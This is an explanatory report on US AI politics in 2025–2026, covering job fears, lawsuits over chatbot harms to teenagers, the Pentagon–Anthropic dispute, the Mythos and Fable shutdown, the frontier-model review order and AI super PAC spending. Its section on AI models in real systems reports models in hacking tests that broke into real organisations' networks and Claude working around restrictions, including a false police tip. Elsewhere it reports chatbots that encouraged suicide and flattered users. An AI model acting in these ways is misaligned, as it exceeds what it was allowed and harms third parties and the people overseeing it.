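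Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect because nobody checks the reasons that employers give. US employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them, under 5%, to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some companies may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told his staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October, but Jassy then said the reason was the company's culture and not really AI, at least not yet. A count of layoffs can also understate AI's effect, because it can't include graduates whom no one hired.

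### What people expect

The public's view is closer to Amodei's than to the economists'. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same share as in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

Pew's figures also provide a rough test of whether fear for jobs is behind the wider unease about AI. The table compares the change in each age group's expectations about jobs with the change in the share who are more concerned than excited about AI.

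| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in points | Change in general concern, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

The last two columns rank the groups in the same order: the more a group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. With only four groups, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and something else could be driving both changes, such as how much each group reads about AI. General concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, even though 72% of them expect job losses. Many of them will retire before the 20 years are up, so they may be expecting other people to lose their jobs.

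At commencement ceremonies in spring 2026, some graduates booed when speakers mentioned AI, and the Associated Press linked the booing to anxiety about the technology. Most of that year's four-year college graduates had started in autumn 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The booing doesn't show what most graduates think, although Pew's survey points in the same direction.

### Strikes and boycotts

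Workers with strong unions had already won contract protections against AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't count AI-written text as a writer's work or make writers use AI. Screen actors also struck that year and won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them for digital copies of themselves. Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 until the summer of 2025. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and almost no young people applying for their first office job do.

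Customer boycotts have had limited effect. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. Angry users flooded its social media accounts and some deleted the app. In August he told investors that the reaction had helped keep daily user growth at the low end of the company's forecast, but daily users had still risen by about 40% in a year.

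In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, Branch (2026) of Public Citizen, an advocate for tighter regulation, blames the companies for the public's distrust. He argues that executives told people their jobs were at risk, fired some of their own programmers and then seemed surprised that the public was not pleased. He offers no evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind, but they certainly made fears about job losses more respectable than they would have been if only unions had voiced them.

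### The parents' lawsuits

Complaints about harm to children had a much clearer path into court. The first major case concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. She also sued Google, which had hired the app's founders and licensed its technology.

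The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 she let most of the case go ahead. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, and she allowed product defect claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling by a trial judge did not bind other courts, but it meant the companies had to face questions under oath about how they had designed the app. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states, which ended those cases without a verdict.

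Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework the previous autumn and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. According to the complaint, he discussed suicide with the chatbot for months, it discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI responded that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

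OpenAI sees the hundred referrals to a helpline in the chat logs as evidence that its safeguards worked. The Raines can reply that the product was badly designed, because the same logs show that it detected danger hundreds of times and kept the conversation going.

MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the Raines' main legal claims as strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. Under strict liability, a family must prove that a product had a defect or lacked a proper warning, and that this caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The rule doesn't apply to services, so that claim depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that design choices such as putting emotional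 intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Even under strict liability, the families have to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, so a death after a long conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. But if safeguards fail for even one in a thousand of these people, they fail for about 1,200 people every week.

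In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination puts the early stages of similar cases before one judge, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

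By December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, who had not yet decided the product question. One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

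Many of the victims in these cases were adults, although public discussion focuses mostly on teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a breakdown of eight of the first cases from the plaintiffs' motion. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Only two of the eight involved minors, so parental controls would not have helped in the other six.

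### Parents in the Senate

On 16 September 2025 Josh Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on harm from AI chatbots. Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a third parent testified, along with a psychologist and an expert from Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that had fought the moratorium on state laws. The parents' evidence came from their children's phones. No company testified, whereas two of the three witnesses at the 2023 hearing on AI rules had been company executives. The next month, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.

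In the same month as the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children. The Trump administration was otherwise trying to remove rules on AI. The orders only gather information and do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general, who are elected in most states and can sue on the public's behalf, wrote to a dozen companies to demand that they stop hurting children. They cited an internal Meta document that Reuters had obtained, which allowed the company's chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passage. The document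 was more damaging than a grieving parent's account because Meta had put the policy in writing.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded better testing and safeguards for chatbots. Their letter cited suicides and followed a Connecticut lawsuit alleging that AI caused delusions that led to a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) announced the letter on 10 December, one day before Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

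OpenAI could still reassure some officials in September 2025. That month Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by what the company had done since the Raine lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later Bonta sued OpenAI too, but over how it tested advanced models rather than over harm to children (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

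### The states sue

Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot in early 2026, accusing Character Technologies of breaking consumer protection and privacy laws by exposing minors to a humanlike chatbot without adequate safeguards (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)). In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. It brought ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraud and one for public nuisance. The lawsuit came weeks before observers expected OpenAI to file for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

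That month a coalition of attorneys general also began a joint investigation of OpenAI. New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for documents on advertising, health data, minors, older people and how it keeps users engaged, according to a source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

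On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The states shared lawyers, and large passages of their complaints were identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when it knew they were not. Their examples include chatbots encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and supporting paranoid delusions. The states also accuse OpenAI of making its chatbots flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them hooked, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

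The model for these suits was New Mexico's case against Meta over its social media platforms, brought under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids misleading consumers. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million, for a total of $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the jury's award corresponds to at least 75,000 violations. The total is roughly $450 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million or so residents. At the same rate, the eight states suing OpenAI, which have about 24 million people, would win more than $10 billion. This is only a rough guide to the possible scale, because the states' laws and evidence differ.

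A consumer protection case also avoids the hardest parts of a family's lawsuit. The state can win by proving that the company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. It may not matter whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the law bars businesses from misleading people about either. OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, that the victims were already in crisis and that it has since added strong protections. The first two arguments are weaker against the states than against the families, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising and a victim's earlier troubles have no bearing on whether OpenAI's safety claims were true.

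Federal preemption would probably not have stopped these suits either, because the White House's March 2026 framework exempted the general consumer laws they rely on. The framework might, however, have blocked claims about users who committed crimes with ChatGPT's help. The attorneys general mostly used older laws rather than the new state AI laws the companies had been fighting.

### From child safety to frontier AI

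Some of the states' demands have little to do with children. The complaints also cover AI agents that hacked other companies, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The eight states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Texas, which filed its own suit on 23 October, asked for an order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and require a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new model (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

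With the evaluator Texas wants, new models would in effect need a licence, roughly as Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. But he wanted a federal agency with expert staff to decide, while Texas would leave the decision to a county judge and whomever the judge appointed. Judges rarely grant such broad orders, and a state court may not have the power to control what a California company develops. Still, attorneys general now consider it appropriate to ask for control of frontier AI in a case about children.

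The states' motives are open to doubt. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued together are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action over xAI's chatbot Grok, which people had used to make fake pornographic images, including of children. Paxton's announcement also repeated parts of Florida's June complaint almost word for word, including the accusation that OpenAI was on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

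Given the shared wording and political ambition behind them, the ten states' lawsuits are not independent judgments that ChatGPT is dangerous. The accusations may still be true, and the chat logs and internal documents will matter more at trial than anyone's ambition to be a senator. The 42 states investigating OpenAI under New York's lead are a better sign of concern across party lines, though they have not accused the company of anything in court.

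### Age checks, teen versions and school bans

The companies changed their products before any court had ruled against them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued, and later added a system that estimates users' ages and asks adults to prove theirs if it guesses wrong. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. In the spring, OpenAI dropped plans for a sexually explicit chatbot after a public backlash (TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026)).

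In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around suicide, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all of the incidents in the eight states' lawsuits may date from before the launch, but the states respond that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

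OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or practical tasks. Neither figure is good evidence about the children in these lawsuits. A small number of teenagers could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without raising the average above 15 minutes, and several of the dead had started out using it for schoolwork. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers, which all of the protections depend on. If the age estimate is too lenient, children get the adult version, and if it is too strict, adults have to give identification to a company many of them don't trust.

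OpenAI also said it wanted "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry". Meta had made the same appeal in August, after agreeing to settle claims by nearly every state for up to $18 billion. A company that has to restrict teenagers benefits if its competitors must do the same, since otherwise teenagers will switch to them. The appeal is also reasonable, because a child who leaves ChatGPT for a less careful chatbot is no safer.

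School districts could act without waiting for the courts or the companies. In September 2026 the country's two largest, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. School bans don't control what children do on their phones at home, where the conversations in most of these lawsuits probably took place, but they put both districts at odds with companies that had been promoting AI in the classroom.

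### Which worry mattered more

Fear of job losses is more widespread than fear of harm to children, but it rests mainly on predictions and has produced little organised opposition outside the unions. A graduate who can't find work has no one to sue, because she usually doesn't know whether AI was a cause, and an employer that hires fewer people because of AI isn't breaking the law. The harms that Bernard and Hendrix describe in the October lawsuits don't include job losses.

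The parents could point to names, dates and transcripts, and existing laws already applied to their cases. They also benefited from a decade of conflict over social media, which had produced experienced lawyers and juries willing to blame a product's design. Matthew Bergman, who represents some of the families suing OpenAI, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center. Child safety mattered politically even before the Raines sued. The failed Blackburn-Cruz deal on state AI laws had made an exception for children's online safety but offered nothing on jobs.

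Between 2024 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 16 points among adults under 30, who are the most likely to be looking for a first job, and by four among those aged 30 to 49, who are the most likely to have children at home. This suggests that harm to children was not the main reason people turned against AI. Jobs probably did more to change young people's opinions, while the deaths of a small number of teenagers did more to make officials act. Officials may do more about jobs if someone finds a document comparable to Meta's chatbot rules, such as a company's written plan to stop hiring graduates and use a model instead.

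## Security scares and Washington's change of position, 2026

While the states were suing AI companies, the federal government was still trying to protect them from regulation. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's AI order, and some of its advisers treated warnings about AI as a lobbying tactic. David Sacks, its AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But in June 2026 the administration ordered a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models, and ten days later it issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

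### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's first big fight with an AI company was over limits the company wanted to place on the government. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. A promise to obey the law would not have satisfied Anthropic, because the law allows some of the uses it wanted to rule out. Emails between Amodei and the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, which a court later released, show that they were fighting over these guardrails, not access to the models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic*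 (2026).

Amodei refused to give way. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and by early March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label required the military to stop using Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon nevertheless kept using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials had credited Maven, a military system that includes Claude, with cutting the time it took to find and strike targets in Iran from days to minutes. Such heavy reliance on one supplier makes the label look like a punishment, but it also gives the Pentagon good reason to worry about what that supplier might do.

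Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process before the designation, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products.

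On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

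### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, during this fight, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations, such as large technology firms and banks, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Critics suspected the claim was a sales pitch, but the research group Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws.

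*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. On 5 May, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release.

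Later that month Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, much as Marcus had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

However, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations, according to press reports cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had also limited access to its model, though less strictly, and the government did not scrutinise it in the same way when the company expanded access.

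### The signing that Trump cancelled

By mid-May officials had spent weeks drafting an executive order on frontier models. Under the draft, companies could volunteer to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan, though technology companies had also pressed to cut the 90 days to 14, according to reports cited in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives went further and urged Trump to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

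Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, when some were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

Sacks had a large part in this. He had left his post in March but still attended briefings on the order, and officials thought he supported it. Shortly before the signing, he told Trump it would slow American companies down in the race with China. He also said the companies were already cooperating, and that a later administration could make the voluntary review compulsory. That last worry was reasonable. Lawyers at Skadden later advised clients that the review could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive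 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reports that they helped persuade the White House to stop. Musk called a similar *Washington Post* story false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. The reports rely on unnamed sources and the denials come from interested parties, so neither is conclusive. An Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

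### Ninety days become thirty

Wiles and Bessent revived the order within two weeks, working with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Trump agreed on Monday 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, and signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

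The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost word for word the same as the leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. CyberScoop described the signed order as "significantly pared-back", but only the time limit was cut, from 90 days to 30. The draft already ruled out any compulsory licence, so Trump did not add that clause to satisfy Sacks. The only other notable change is a formal role for the commerce secretary, whose department had been competing with the intelligence agencies to run the tests.

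Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. The review therefore does not cover chatbots for children, job losses or biological weapons. The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as banks and utilities, and not before its public release, as most news reports said. If the partners then spend a few weeks fixing their software, the public will wait longer than a month.

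Agencies had until 1 August to design the review, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A company that stays out of the review faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to win government contracts. The government was short of people to do the work. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) notes that the main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

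Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need for something it had dismantled in its first year. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

The AI companies were divided over the order, as they were in the midterm campaign, where Anthropic and OpenAI's backers funded rival super PACs. They still got much of what they wanted. Supporters of a review got a shorter one, and opponents retained the promise that it would stay voluntary. Trump had also waited for the industry's consent before signing. The companies could no longer keep government review of their models off the agenda, but they had a strong say in how it would work.

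### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released two stronger models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using its full hacking abilities. Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, and was mostly for vetted organisations (Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

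At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring it from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, which it did that night. The government had previously used export controls on AI mainly to keep chips and other hardware from foreign buyers, but this time it used them to make a company withdraw a product worldwide, including in the United States.

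The directive gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, had turned up only minor flaws that were already known, and would probably also work on GPT-5.5, which was under no such controls. The company argued that no one could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

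Some observers saw the directive as another attack on a company the administration disliked. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, called it "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was meant to punish Anthropic or to protect national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that if a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, it should expect some government to believe it. This is a good point about publicity, but it doesn't explain why the government took no such action against GPT-5.5.

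In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let the government test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

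The review Trump had ordered was still officially voluntary. But every AI company had seen the government take a leading model off the market in an evening, without a court order or a published reason, and Anthropic agree to pre-release testing when its model returned. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors would not want another shutdown. The result was roughly what Sacks had feared, although the government had used an older power over exports rather than the order he had opposed.

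### AI models in real systems

During the scares over Mythos and Fable, officials worried about what criminals or foreign governments might do with a model. From late July, the companies disclosed incidents in which models had broken into real systems without any criminal or foreign government being involved.

Companies test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated network. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic described four cases in which testers had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported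 that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact as minimal but stopped using the live internet in its internal evaluations.

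The hacking-test incidents began when people mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. That makes them less alarming than a model escaping on its own, but more relevant to ordinary life, because people will keep making such mistakes. Reviewing who gets access to a model would not prevent these mistakes, so the incidents are a better argument for being able to stop a model quickly.

### Super Intelligence and the kill switch

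The White House responded to the growing unease mostly with new terminology and agreements. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives and signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

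Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its job was to keep America in the lead and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans" (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). It was a team of four led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

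Members of Congress wanted stronger powers. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who had put the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 tax bill, now supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, planned a bill that would create a federal standards agency and give the government an "emergency switch" to shut models down. Senator Maria Cantwell called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, expected none of the competing bills to pass in 2026, partly because the parties still disagreed about preemption.

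The Fable episode had already shown that a company can switch off, within hours, a model it runs on its own computers. A kill switch would be much less effective against a model that people have downloaded, such as one of Meta's Llama models, because nobody controls all the copies. Congress could add rules for when officials may use such a power and how a company can challenge its use, as Anthropic had asked.

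In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses, which the companies had reported to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because other countries and labs could make the same discoveries.

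### Voters or security findings

Officials may have changed their position because of voters or because of what they learned about the models. The German Marshall Fund's analysis of the June order cites both, "the midterms and Mythos". The evidence that voters mattered includes Bannon's letter and a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, but independent pollsters have also found Republicans worried about AI. Wiles, who helped revive the order, had helped run Trump's 2024 campaign and would have known how his voters felt.

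The timing fits the security explanation better, at least until the summer. Public concern had been about as high since 2023 without changing the administration's position, but the order came within two months of Mythos. It also dealt only with hacking. An order designed to win votes would probably have covered jobs, children or electricity bills, and Trump would probably have signed it on camera.

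Trump's actions in the autumn look more like campaigning. He renamed AI, presented the accord and launched the Super Intelligence Force within five weeks of the midterms, and none of these steps did much about any particular danger. The NSA's request, however, suggests a security motive, since the agency made it privately and it became public only after the election.

Neither explanation accounts for how the government treated Anthropic. It blacklisted the company in a contract dispute, limited access to Mythos but not to GPT-5.5, and took Fable offline over a flaw that Anthropic said other models shared. Judge Lin found illegal retaliation in the contract dispute. No court has made such a finding about the export controls, and the jailbreak may have been worse than Anthropic admitted. Even so, the administration's hostility probably made it more willing to act.

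Security findings seem to have started the change, and public opinion made it easier because few voters supported Sacks's side. The companies still supplied most of the findings. Nguyen, one of the two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see". Officials knew about Mythos because Anthropic announced it, and about the weaknesses in cryptography because OpenAI and Anthropic told them.

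## Election spending by AI companies and their backers, August 2025 to November 2026

Only Congress could override state AI laws, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them. About eight weeks later, in August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to help elect a friendlier Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that the network was starting with $100 million and would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

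### A method borrowed from cryptocurrency

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Molly White's technology newsletter, Citation Needed. Fairshake raised a very large fund before the 2024 elections and spent heavily against a few politicians who wanted strict rules for cryptocurrency, the best known of whom was Sherrod Brown of Ohio. When Brown lost his Senate seat that November, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake also spent smaller sums supporting many candidates who were almost certain to win.

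Attacking one critic can influence all the others. With $100 million, Leading the Future could afford only about twelve campaigns costing $8 million each, in a Congress of 535 members. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill doesn't know whom the super PAC will target, and may find it safer to avoid the subject. Spending on candidates who are almost certain to win earns goodwill from people who will probably vote on AI bills for years, and their victories make the super PAC look powerful. This strategy depends on politicians believing that the money decides elections, even if it doesn't.

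AI companies and their backers don't need voters to like the industry, because their ads can be about other subjects. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad supporting Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress who went on to win the nomination. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that it did not explicitly mention AI, only Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China".

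### Who paid for the two networks

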